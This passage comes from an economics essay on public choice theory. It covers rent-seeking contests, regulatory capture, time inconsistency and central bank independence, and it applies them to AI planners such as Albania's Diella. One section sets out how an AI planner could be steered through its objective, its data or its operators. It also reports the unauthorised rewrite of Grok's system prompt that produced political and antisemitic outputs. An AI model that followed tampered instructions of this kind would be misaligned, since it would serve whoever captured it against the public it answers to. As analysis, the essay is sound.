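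Public jobs usually pay less than private ones in Russia and Denmark, but more in many developing countries. In Moscow, the students who wanted to join the federal civil service, which pays better than other public work, were more like those heading for private firms. Relative pay therefore fits these cases better than corruption does, although three countries are too few to settle the question.

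Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, ran a similar game with 1,091 prospective public employees in 10 countries and found more cheating in countries with more corruption. Their data were preliminary. The researchers also did not compare these students with students heading for private jobs, so the pattern may reflect how honest people in each country are in general.

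The dice games also test the claim that everyone is a knave. No one could detect a lie, so a player who cared only about money would have claimed every prize. Only two of the 669 students in Bangalore reported 42 sixes. In Copenhagen, about a fifth of the students cheated practically every time, about 15% hardly ever did, and the rest fell in between. The sums were small, but Olsen and colleagues cite a review that found rewards up to 500 times larger made little difference to how much people lied.

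### Two replies and what they cost

Buchanan replied in his Nobel lecture that his critics had attacked a stronger assumption than he needed. In a passage that Cafe Hayek reproduces, he says they take the theory to mean that people maximise their wealth, which plainly isn't always true, and he admits that overzealous users of the theory had encouraged the mistake. He assumed only that people place some value on their wealth, income or social position. That value need not outweigh their other aims or make them malicious.

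All the evidence above is consistent with that assumption, but it predicts much less than the one it replaces. Suppose the official who sets the brick tax wants the town's welfare, but also values each pound of revenue his department collects as much as k pounds of welfare. His best tax per load is then

t = (20 + 60k) / (1 + 2k).

| Weight on revenue (k) | Tax per load | Welfare lost compared with the best tax |
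|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20.00 | £0 |
| 0.1 | £21.67 | £1,400 |
| 0.5 | £25.00 | £12,500 |
| 1 | £26.67 | £22,200 |
| Revenue is all that matters | £30.00 | £50,000 |

Buchanan's minimal assumption, that k is above zero, implies that the tax will be higher than £20, but the excess could be anywhere from a few pence to nearly £10. A critic has to estimate k to show that the official will do serious harm. Critics who use the Leviathan model skip that estimate by assuming that only revenue matters. Even the predicted direction can be wrong if the official has other motives that pull the opposite way, such as sympathy for the builders, or if a reward crowds out his public spirit. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1988) made the related point that Buchanan's work on constitutions was not predictive science because it covered only how individual interests might affect political outcomes.

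The British economist Timothy Besley replies to the critics differently in *Political Selection* (2005) and the book *Principled Agents?* (2006). He assumes that politicians differ in honesty and competence, so the quality of government depends on who gets into office as well as on the incentives they face there.

Suppose 100 mayors can each serve two terms. Sixty are honest, and each of the other 40 would steal £1 million a term if it were in their interest. If the dishonest mayors place little value on the job, all 40 steal in the first term, taking £40 million. Voters vote them out and choose replacements from the same mix of candidates, so 16 of the new mayors are dishonest and steal £16 million. If the dishonest mayors value the job enough to behave in order to keep it, nobody steals in the first term. But voters cannot tell who is honest, so they re-elect everyone, and all 40 steal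 £1 million each in the second term.

The incentive saves £16 million in this example but leaves more thieves in office. If mayors learned to steal twice as much by their second term, the attractive job would cost the public £80 million, compared with £56 million for the unattractive one. Better pay might also change who stands for election, as the Danish students' answers suggest.

The Indian nurses illustrate both parts of Besley's argument. Hanna and Wang drew them from an earlier experiment in which Iqbal Dhaliwal and Hanna monitored attendance with a biometric device. Attendance and the birth weights of local babies both improved, so incentives mattered. But nurses who faced the same rules differed in how often they were absent, and their dice scores helped predict their absences.

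Besley's approach can make sharper predictions than Buchanan's minimal assumption, but only if the analyst knows how many officials are dishonest, how much they value the job and how much voters can see. Without that information, an analyst can fit the theory to almost any record. For example, honest mayors would have a clean first term, but so would dishonest mayors who wanted a second. The final term is more informative, because dishonest mayors no longer have a reason to pretend.

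### When to assume self-interest

The evidence suggests considering the decision before the person making it. Self-interest is the better starting assumption when the decision-maker stands to gain or lose a lot, can settle the matter alone and is hard for outsiders to monitor, like a purchasing officer choosing between suppliers or a mayor awarding building contracts in a final term. Public spirit, or at least ideology, is a better starting assumption when acting on principle requires almost no personal sacrifice, as for a voter in a large election or a legislator voting on wolf hunting.

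How self-interested officials are when they take office should depend partly on pay and perks. An office that pays much more than similar private work, or offers easy access to bribes, will probably attract more people motivated by money. Modest pay and little opportunity for bribery should attract fewer of them, but may also put off able candidates who need the money.

The analyst can then check the starting point against what officials do. One way is to compare the same officials before and after their incentives change, for example when an audit begins or when they enter their last term. If their behaviour hardly changes, as with Matsusaka's legislators, those incentives probably don't drive it. Another way is to compare different people in the same post. Two senators from one state answer to the same voters, so if they vote differently, their own beliefs or their parties must explain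 part of the difference, and a single assumed motive would be wrong for at least one of them.

For the brick tax, the most useful fact would be where the revenue goes. If it all goes into a national budget and the official who sets the rate earns a fixed salary, £20 is a reasonable first prediction, and misjudging the smoke damage is the bigger risk. If his department keeps the revenue, the prediction should move towards £30. How far depends on what comparable departments have charged when they kept the revenue.

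## Who would fight to control the planner

People can still gain by controlling a planner who wants nothing for himself. The builders care about the rate of the brick tax whether the official who sets it is honest or corrupt. The fifth check is therefore to assume that the planner is honest and work out who would gain by steering him, how much they would spend, and whether anyone would spend as much to stop them.

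### The waste in fighting over a transfer

Economists once thought that monopolies and tariffs did little damage overall, because most of what customers lost in higher prices went to the protected firms. Arnold Harberger estimated in 1954 that monopoly in American manufacturing cost less than a tenth of one per cent of national income. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) compared these transfers to burglary. Burglary also only moves goods from one person to another, but burglars spend time and money on it, householders buy locks, and the town pays for police. Similarly, firms may spend money to get a tariff, and the people who would have to pay it may spend money to prevent it.

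Anne Krueger introduced the term rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). A rent is income above what a person or asset could earn in its next best use, and rent-seeking means spending resources to win a transfer or privilege rather than to produce anything. Krueger studied countries that limited imports by licence, where licence holders could buy abroad at the world price and sell at home for much more. Where officials allocated licences by factory size, firms had a reason to build new capacity even while their existing machines stood idle. She estimated rents at 7.3% of national income in India in 1964, and rents on import licences alone at about 15% of national product in Turkey in 1968.

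Those figures measure the value of the licences. Krueger used them to estimate waste by assuming that rivals spend about as much competing for the licences as the licences are worth. Some of that spending may be bribes, which transfer money without using up resources, although people may then waste effort competing for the jobs that attract bribes.

### How much rivals spend

Tullock gave a way to calculate the spending in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). His contest works like a raffle, in which each rival's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. Suppose the prize is worth V, one rival spends x, and the others spend Y between them. That rival expects to gain

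V · x / (x + Y) − x.

It should keep spending until one more pound adds exactly a pound to the prize it expects, which happens when VY / (x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equal rivals, they all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting this into the condition gives

x = V(n − 1) / n²,

and the total for all n rivals is V(n − 1) / n. The table shows the result for a prize of 100.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain after spending |
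|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

If two firms had fought over each Turkish licence, they would have spent about 7.5% of national product on the fight, and ten firms would have spent 13.5%. Krueger's assumption is nearly right when there are many rivals. These figures assume a raffle. If the biggest spender always won, even two rivals would on average spend the whole prize between them. Roman Sheremeta reported in a 2013 survey of laboratory experiments that players in such raffles usually spend more than the formula predicts.

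Abolishing the brick tax would be worth £1,000,000 a year to the builders, and keeping it is worth £400,000 to the neighbours. In the same model, rivals spend in proportion to what they have at stake. The builders spend about £204,000 and the neighbours about £82,000, and the builders win 71% of the time. Together they spend about £286,000, which is more than the £200,000 the tax adds to the town's welfare. If all that spending is waste, the town would be better off without the power to levy the tax, even though an honest planner would always use it well.

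This assumes that the neighbours act as one. If 4,000 neighbours each lose £100 a year to smoke and decide alone what to give to the campaign, a neighbour who gives a pound gets only his own £100 share of any success. The whole group therefore spends only as much as a single rival with £100 at stake. The builders spend about £100, the neighbours spend a penny between them, and the builders almost always win. Low spending can therefore mean that one side has almost no opposition. This is one possible answer to Tullock's question of why American firms spend so little on politics compared with what government decisions are worth to them. Another is that political donations buy less than people suppose.

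### How often anyone has shown capture

George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation predicts that the side with more concentrated interests wins, a prediction later tested by the deregulation of American airlines and trucking. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry or group steers the regulator meant to regulate it. Some of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries were taking their freight. Stigler found that limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had more lorries, and in states where railway journeys were longer and so faced less competition from lorries. The pattern fits his theory but does not show that anyone lobbied for a particular limit.

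In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that people claim capture much more often than they demonstrate it. They thought a convincing case has to say what the public interest would have required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. A policy that suits an industry is therefore not enough by itself to show capture. Carpenter had earlier shown that an honest drug regulator could approve the products of large, familiar firms faster because it knew more about them.

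Some studies come closer to the standard. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners who later took jobs with law firms had granted more patents to the firms that hired them, and those patents seemed to be of lower quality. The researchers compared this with how the same examiners treated other firms, so they did not need their own view of the ideal policy. However, the benefit an examiner could hand out was small, and the method works only where officials make thousands of comparable decisions, which rules out a town that sets one brick tax a year.

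### What there is to win if the planner takes no bribes

Suppose an AI planner sets the brick tax, and no bribe, job offer or threat can change its decision. The tax still costs the builders just as much, so they have as much to gain from lowering it. They now have to influence the planner's decisions through its objective, its data or the people who operate it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper consider an AI that plans a whole economy. Political bodies choose its aims, and the system turns them into a reward function, which scores each possible outcome. Gmeiner and Harper conclude that computers make socialism "more of a public choice issue than an economic calculation issue". They also expect the system's goals to change under political pressure, which is one reason they think a finite planning horizon, such as five years, is more realistic than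 an infinite one. Even a planner that sets a single tax needs somebody to write its objective.

The brickworks figures show how much each route could be worth. A planner that counts every pound equally and knows that each load does £20 of damage charges £20.

| What the builders achieve | Tax per load | Builders gain per year | Town loses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £20.00 | £0 | £0 |
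| Data: the planner receives a damage estimate of £10 | £10.00 | £450,000 | £50,000 |
| Objective: a builder's pound counts as £1.25 | £6.67 | £622,000 | £89,000 |
| Operators: the council suspends the tax | £0 | £1,000,000 | £200,000 |

In the second row, the builders only have to pay for studies that find little smoke damage and make sure they reach the planner. The planner then works out the best tax for a town with less smoke damage than the real one. In the third row, the builders change one number in the objective. They have a respectable argument for doing so, since many people think a poorer person's pound should count for more. Whose welfare an AI should serve is a separate question, but the builders would pay a lot to choose the answer.

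An incorruptible planner can make the contest more even but also more expensive. Suppose that builders used to rely on bribes, and that without them each pound they spend is half as effective as a pound the neighbours spend. In the model with organised neighbours, the builders' chance of winning falls from 71% to 56%. But total spending rises from £286,000 to about £346,000, because people spend more when the contest is closer. If lobbying and commissioned research replace the bribes, more of the spending is also wasted.

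### One contest for twenty years, or one every year

In the contest model, a town saves no money by fixing the planner's objective for a long time so that rivals fight over it only once. Suppose control of the objective is worth 100 a year to each of two equal rivals. If they fight every year, they spend 50 a year between them, or 1,000 over 20 years. If they fight once for a 20-year objective, the prize is 2,000 and they spend half of it, which is also 1,000. The totals stay equal if the rivals discount later years, as long as they discount gains and costs alike. A single contest would be cheaper only if each contest also had a fixed cost, such as hiring a campaign staff.

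The outcomes differ much more than the costs. With yearly contests, each rival can expect about ten years of control, and the chance that either rival wins all 20 contests is about one in half a million. With a single contest, the winner has control for all 20 years.

Suppose two rivals have equal chances of setting the planner's objective, and one's objective would harm the public by 30 a year while the other's would do no harm. If their chances never change, the expected harm over 20 years is 300 whether they compete every year or once for the whole period. Now suppose they compete every year, and after the first harmful year the public backs the other rival strongly enough to cut the harmful one's chances to one in ten in every later contest. The expected number of harmful years falls from ten to about 2.8, and the expected harm from 300 to 84. If the objective is fixed for 20 years, the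 public learns the same thing but has no later contest in which to act on it, so the expected harm stays at 300.

Two considerations weaken the case for yearly contests over a fixed 20-year objective. First, a rival that wins one year may use its control to win the next, for instance by choosing who collects the planner's data. If it could win nearly every later round this way, yearly contests would be much like a single one. Second, people who write a 20-year objective cannot be sure what they will want in its last years. A builder may have moved into timber by then, so he has less reason to fight for cheap bricks. James Buchanan and Tullock relied on this kind of uncertainty in *The Calculus of Consent* when they argued that people can agree on constitutional rules more easily than on particular policies. Uncertainty reduces the fighting less when interests are lasting, as they are for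 a firm that owns the clay. A separate argument for a fixed objective is that it may help a planner keep its promises.

A single AI planner that sets taxes, awards contracts and allocates housing is worth as much to whoever captures it as three separate planners combined, so the model predicts the same total spending on the fight for control. But with a single planner, the town would lose the chance that different people control each of these functions.

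### Albania's Diella

Albania has come closest to announcing an AI planner. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) records his promise that Albania's public tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Parliament approved his government a week later, after the government showed it a video in which Diella's avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

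Rama's case for Diella was a version of the public choice critique. He told the New York Times in January 2026 that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and is not afraid of reprisals (Ta Nea, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026). He called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is hard. An AI system might solve the problem if it were only favouritism among officials.

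Diella has so far done much less than its title of minister suggests. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's public services website. Jakes reported in the New York Times article *Diella's creators accused of corruption* that its practical work in early 2026 was helping people apply online for documents and appointments for which they had once paid bribes. It was soon to begin summarising bids for government contracts and judging from the submitted data which bidder was best qualified. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, published in Uruguay in September 2026, reported that Diella had no ministry, staff or budget, and that the government had never named a person legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who that person is.

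El País also reported that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network looked into Diella almost a year after the appointment and could not establish what part it played in tenders. The head of the public procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the network that the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. This makes it hard to believe a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations, which, according to Jakes, found that the AI minister had already made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Jakes thought nobody could measure the effect on corruption.

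The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and runs it. AKSHI also runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure. It reports directly to the prime minister, as the Swiss journalist Anliker noted. In the table's terms, AKSHI is the operator.

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), SPAK suspects the two of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, and names two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, as its leaders. Prosecutors allege that members used threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw their appeals, so that companies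 chosen in advance won. Firms linked to Beqiraj had received about 2.1 billion lek (roughly €21 million) in AKSHI contracts.

By August 2026 the investigation covered 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). French police had arrested Beqiraj in July, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police arrested Agasi in the port of Durrës on 26 August. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later reversed part of the decision. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported claims that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. It added that prosecutors suspect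 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

These are still allegations. By mid-August prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two company owners, but had indicted none of them. In October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*, Karçanaj had to report to the prosecutors twice a month and the investigation was continuing. IntelliNews reported that the tenders at issue did not include Diella's development, and El País reported that there was no sign of anyone using Diella's platform for wrongdoing. Tirana Times has also pointed out that firms that won AKSHI contracts made very high profits relative to revenue. Inflated prices would produce such profits, but software firms can have high margins without cheating.

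If the allegations are true, they show two ways of rigging a tender that would work just as well if an honest machine were the judge. The first is to frighten off competitors. In the contest among ten firms for a prize of 100, each expects to gain only 1 after its spending. A firm that scares the other nine into withdrawing takes the full 100. Diella would then correctly choose the best of the remaining bids.

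A second way to rig a tender is to write the criteria for one firm. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* describes the accusation that the two officials favoured certain companies through criteria they had set unlawfully. Suppose three firms bid £8 million, £9 million and £12 million for a contract, and the specification demands a certificate that only the most expensive bidder holds. Even a perfectly impartial evaluator would reject the two cheaper bids, and its impartiality would make the result look fairer than if a suspect official had scored them. So even if Diella did everything Rama promised, it would remove only one opportunity for corruption, the scoring of bids.

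Jakes also reported a worry that someone might program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption or feed it inaccurate data. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on the Western Balkans at King's College London, replied that only time would tell, and noted that the government had not interfered with the investigation of AKSHI. The case supports him in one respect, since prosecutors in a special unit dating from 2019, outside the chain of command, uncovered the alleged scheme without Diella. The people who build and operate a planner need this kind of check at least as much as the planner does.

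On 17 November 2026, while presenting a new model for centralising public procurement, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, for the public broadcaster). He still spoke of the systems' control over tenders as something to come. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also said anyone with doubts could check the process by hand and losing bidders could go through every page.

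Manual checks work well against a biased score, because a losing bidder has the knowledge and motive to find one, but they work poorly against threats. SPAK alleges that bidders who complained were pressured to withdraw. Centralising procurement may make it easier to monitor, but it also makes one set of operators responsible for more contracts, so winning them over is worth more.

### Fights over what AI models may say and do

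Diella's operators are accused of rigging other contracts, not of altering Diella itself. Examples of people changing a working system's instructions, or fighting over who may do so, come from the companies that make general-purpose AI models. None of these models sets public policy, but people can fight over their objectives, data and operators as they could over a planner's.

The easiest way to control the planner is through its operators. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that early on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. According to the company, the new instructions were to give a particular answer on a political subject.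 xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor answers around the clock.

In July Grok produced antisemitic posts, some praising Hitler. This time xAI blamed old instructions that an update to the software around the model had brought in for 16 hours. The instructions were to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people.

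These accounts come from the company, which did not say who made the May change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was an employee's private campaign. Either way, the case shows a gap in the contest formula, which assumes that everyone has to spend to win. A person with access to the prompt can rewrite a few lines for nothing. Publishing prompts makes this kind of tampering easier to spot, but it does not reveal changes to the training data, where a slant would be harder to find.

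Governments can use their purchasing power to influence how AI models behave. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion policies as an example of dogma to be kept out of the models. The order doesn't cover what firms sell to the public, and it lets suppliers show that they comply by disclosing things such as system prompts.

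Supporters can reasonably say that the order protects the public from a slant that developers might hide in their products, but it also lets the administration in office decide what counts as neutral. The next president could keep the same two principles and name a different dogma. Presidential elections at least give those who disagree with the definition a chance to change it every four years.

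The US Defense Department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal in a public statement on 26 February 2026. The department replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. Within a day OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department.

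Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, and in April an appeal court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, and a company may refuse to build what it thinks is dangerous. Since each side had a principle to defend as well as something to gain, the dispute is not clear evidence of rent-seeking by either. It does show that a supplier's limits are weak when the customer can punish it and a competitor is ready to take the contract. Limits written into an AI planner's objective would last only as long as everyone able to remove them chose to keep them.

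AI firms and their investors also spend money to influence the people who write the rules. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light national regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger safeguards.

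If these were the only two rivals in a Tullock contest, the sums would suggest that the first group had about six times as much at stake as the second. But spending reflects only the stakes of people who have organised. Millions of people whose jobs or benefits an AI system might affect could have more at stake in total than both groups, yet like the 4,000 neighbours they would hardly appear in the spending. The donations also do not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which would require a particular rule, an account of what the public interest required of it, and evidence that the donors changed it.

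## Can the planner keep its promises?

A planner that is honest, well informed and beyond the reach of lobbyists can still fail, because people act today on what they expect it to do later. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The sixth check is to find the promises in an argument about a planner and work out what would stop the planner from breaking them once people had relied on them.

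### How a benevolent planner comes to break its word

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, assumed that society agreed on a fixed objective and that policymakers knew the size and timing of all the effects of their actions. They showed that even then, policymakers who always choose the best action for the current situation usually end up with a worse result than they could have had.

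One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that 100 families would each gain £10,000 by living there, for a total of £1 million. Floods would do £5 million of damage to their houses. A levee would prevent it for £3 million, paid mostly by taxpayers elsewhere. The country does best if nobody builds there, because the levee and the flood damage would each cost more than the families gain. But once the houses are there, spending £3 million to save £5 million is the right decision. The families foresee this and build, the government puts up the levee, and the country is £2 million worse off. A promise never to build the levee would have kept the families away if they had believed it. A law against building houses there works better, because it applies before any are built.

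This happens even though Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future at every step. The government decides whether to build the levee after the families have moved in, so it has no reason to consider that they came because they expected it to protect them.

The promised patent on a smokeless kiln raises the same difficulty. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that few people would abolish patents just because free copying is best once an invention exists. Most would instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost of a monopoly. People already compare rules when they think about patents, and Kydland and Prescott wanted them to do the same for the rest of economic policy.

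The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains why the two won that year's Nobel prize, applies the argument to taxes on savings and wages. Before people save, the best plan is to tax each more heavily the less the tax discourages it. After they have saved, a tax on the income from savings discourages nothing, so a government that wants to spare workers takes all of that income. People foresee this and save nothing. Wages then bear the whole tax, and everyone is worse off than under the original plan. Olson's stationary bandit would seize a mill if he expected to lose power soon, but a kind ruler who expected to stay in power might also seize it, to lighten the tax on workers.

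Within public choice, Buchanan had already come close to this idea in 1975, when he described the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which someone who always helps people in need gives them less reason to avoid needing help. The Academy says he identified a closely related problem but did not formally analyze government policy.

### The inflation example

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example is inflation. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that each extra percentage point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the American public debt by about $10 billion in real terms.

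They wrote the losses from inflation as a formula. With one choice of numbers, it is

L = π²/2 − 2(π − πᵉ),

where π is the inflation rate and πᵉ is the rate people expected. The first term is the harm done by inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise. The policymaker is benevolent, so L is the loss to an ordinary member of the public.

Suppose the policymaker chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations. A little more inflation then adds harm at the rate π and benefit at the rate 2, so the policymaker raises inflation to π = 2. People understand this and expect 2, so nobody is surprised and the loss is 2²/2 = 2. If a binding promise held inflation at zero, people would expect zero and the loss would be zero.

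| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker is free to choose each year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A promise of zero binds the policymaker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People believe a promise of zero and the policymaker breaks it | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A negative loss is a gain, so breaking a believed promise improves matters by 2. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation. The public shares the gain, so a vote at that moment would favour breaking the promise. But the temptation leaves everyone worse off on average, because people who know about it will never believe the promise.

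### Ways to make a promise hold

Kydland and Prescott suggested laws that take effect only after a delay. If wage contracts last a year and any change in inflation policy takes effect after two, the policymaker cannot surprise anyone who has already signed. A rule need not always prescribe the same action. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule such as "no flood relief" from one that specifies in advance a different response to each circumstance. But the Academy points out that legislated rules have to be fairly simple in practice, so they deal badly with unexpected events.

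A policymaker who expects to stay in office might keep a promise to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect inflation of 2 for one year and then trust the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2 now and loses 2 next year. Because the policymaker discounts next year's loss, reputation alone cannot hold inflation at zero. The lowest inflation it can support is 2(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the policymaker's discount factor. This is about 0.1 when q is 0.9, and 0.67 when q is 0.5.

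If people stayed suspicious for two years, a promise of zero inflation would hold whenever q was above about 0.62. Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to say how long the suspicion would last. The survey *“Rules Rather Than Discretion” After Twenty Five Years* adds that economists have said little about how central bankers acquire a reputation.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who is what economists call conservative, meaning one who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker gives the harm from inflation twice the weight the public does, inflation in the example falls from 2 to 1, and the public's loss falls from 2 to 0.5. An even stricter banker would reduce the loss further, as long as surprise inflation were equally useful every year.

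Suppose an extra point of surprise inflation is worth nothing in ordinary years and 4 in emergencies such as recessions, and that half of all years are emergencies. The policymaker can see which kind of year it is, but people have to agree on their wages before they know.

| Who decides | Inflation in ordinary years | Inflation in emergencies | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policymaker with the public's preferences | 0 | 4 | 0 |
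| A fixed promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A banker who counts inflation's harm double | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| The best possible rule | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Free choice and a fixed promise do equally well in this example, but free choice would do better if the value of surprise varied more. The conservative banker does better than either, because he still provides some help in emergencies and people expect less inflation than under free choice. The best rule lowers prices in ordinary years, so that people expect no inflation on average and a surprise in an emergency can still help. Barro and Gordon call this "biting the bullet." Lowering prices hurts, so a government under such a rule would be tempted not to do it.

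### Does delegation only move the problem?

A government that appoints a conservative banker can also dismiss him. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (McCallum 1995) argued that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the problem, because the government faces the same temptation when it decides whether to enforce the contract. McCallum also doubted that the problem was as serious as the theory implied, because a central banker who understands the model can decline to create surprise inflation.

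Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, agreed in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004) that rules, contracts and conservative bankers move the problem "one step back". But he thought that telling bankers to "just do it" did not explain why some countries had managed it in some periods and others had not.

Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, defend delegation because a government loses something by replacing its central banker. In Barro and Gordon's example with a discount factor of 0.9, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2 and loses 1.8. If it lost more than another 0.2 by sacking the banker, it would keep the promise. Delegation therefore works where governments find it difficult to undo, so the rules for dismissal matter as well as the central bank's legal status.

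Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, was a more thorough sceptic. Danny Reviews' *Central Banking*, a review of his lectures, quotes him as saying that academics had focused on "either the wrong problem or a nonproblem". The Academy's version of the model shows how he could be right. The policymaker in it aims for less unemployment than the economy can sustain without surprise inflation. If central bankers aim only for the sustainable rate, they have no temptation to create surprise inflation, and inflation is zero. The dispute is therefore partly about what central bankers want. In *Monetary Policy Today* (2006), Blinder considered the debate over, but noted Alex Cukierman's argument that the inflation bias returns if central bankers worry about high unemployment and don't mind when it is unusually low.

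### The record of independent central banks

New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks, mostly in the 1990s. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined the results of dozens of such studies in 2010 and still found some effect after correcting for journals' preference for studies that found one.

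Comparisons between countries cannot easily show that central bank independence causes low inflation, because a public that hates inflation may demand both. King cites a survey in which 90% of Germans born before 1940, but only 51% of those born from 1950 onwards, called controlling inflation one of the most important missions of economic policy. The generation that remembered hyperinflation also created Germany's central bank, so those memories could explain both the bank's independence and the country's low inflation.

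Blinder wrote in 2006 that the argument over whether central banks should be independent was "all but over". In 2022 inflation passed 9% in the United States and 10% in the euro area and Britain, all of which had independent central banks. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory concerns a lasting inflation bias, while much of the 2022 rise came from the pandemic and energy prices. Inflation was below 4% in all three by the end of 2024.

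Turkey shows what can happen when a leader can easily dismiss central bankers. President Erdoğan removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and the bank cut interest rates while prices were rising fast. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Erdoğan also held the unusual view that high interest rates cause inflation, so the case involves a mistaken theory as well as broken promises.

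The American arrangements came under pressure in August 2025, when President Trump announced that he was dismissing a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, over mortgage allegations that she denied. She sued and stayed in her post while the courts considered the case. In January 2026 the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, said that the Justice Department was threatening him with criminal charges because the Fed had not followed the president's preferences on interest rates. Driffill and Rotondi's argument depends on how hard it is to remove a central banker, which is at issue in both disputes.

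Some economists dispute the benefits of central bank independence altogether. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues that it entrenches one side's political interests under cover of a technical argument. He asks whose preferences a banker insulated from elections will follow, a question that remains even for someone who accepts that promises are hard to keep.

### A planner whose rule people can inspect

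An AI planner might solve part of this problem. People cannot directly observe how much a central banker dislikes inflation, so they have to judge from his record. With an AI planner, they could run a copy through thousands of simulated years and see what it chose. Its operators could also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, so that people could later check that the same version was still running.

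In theory, such openness can help. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that two computer programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a game where self-interested people who play only once would cheat each other. Each program cooperates only if the other's code matches its own, so if one is rewritten to cheat, the other won't cooperate with it.

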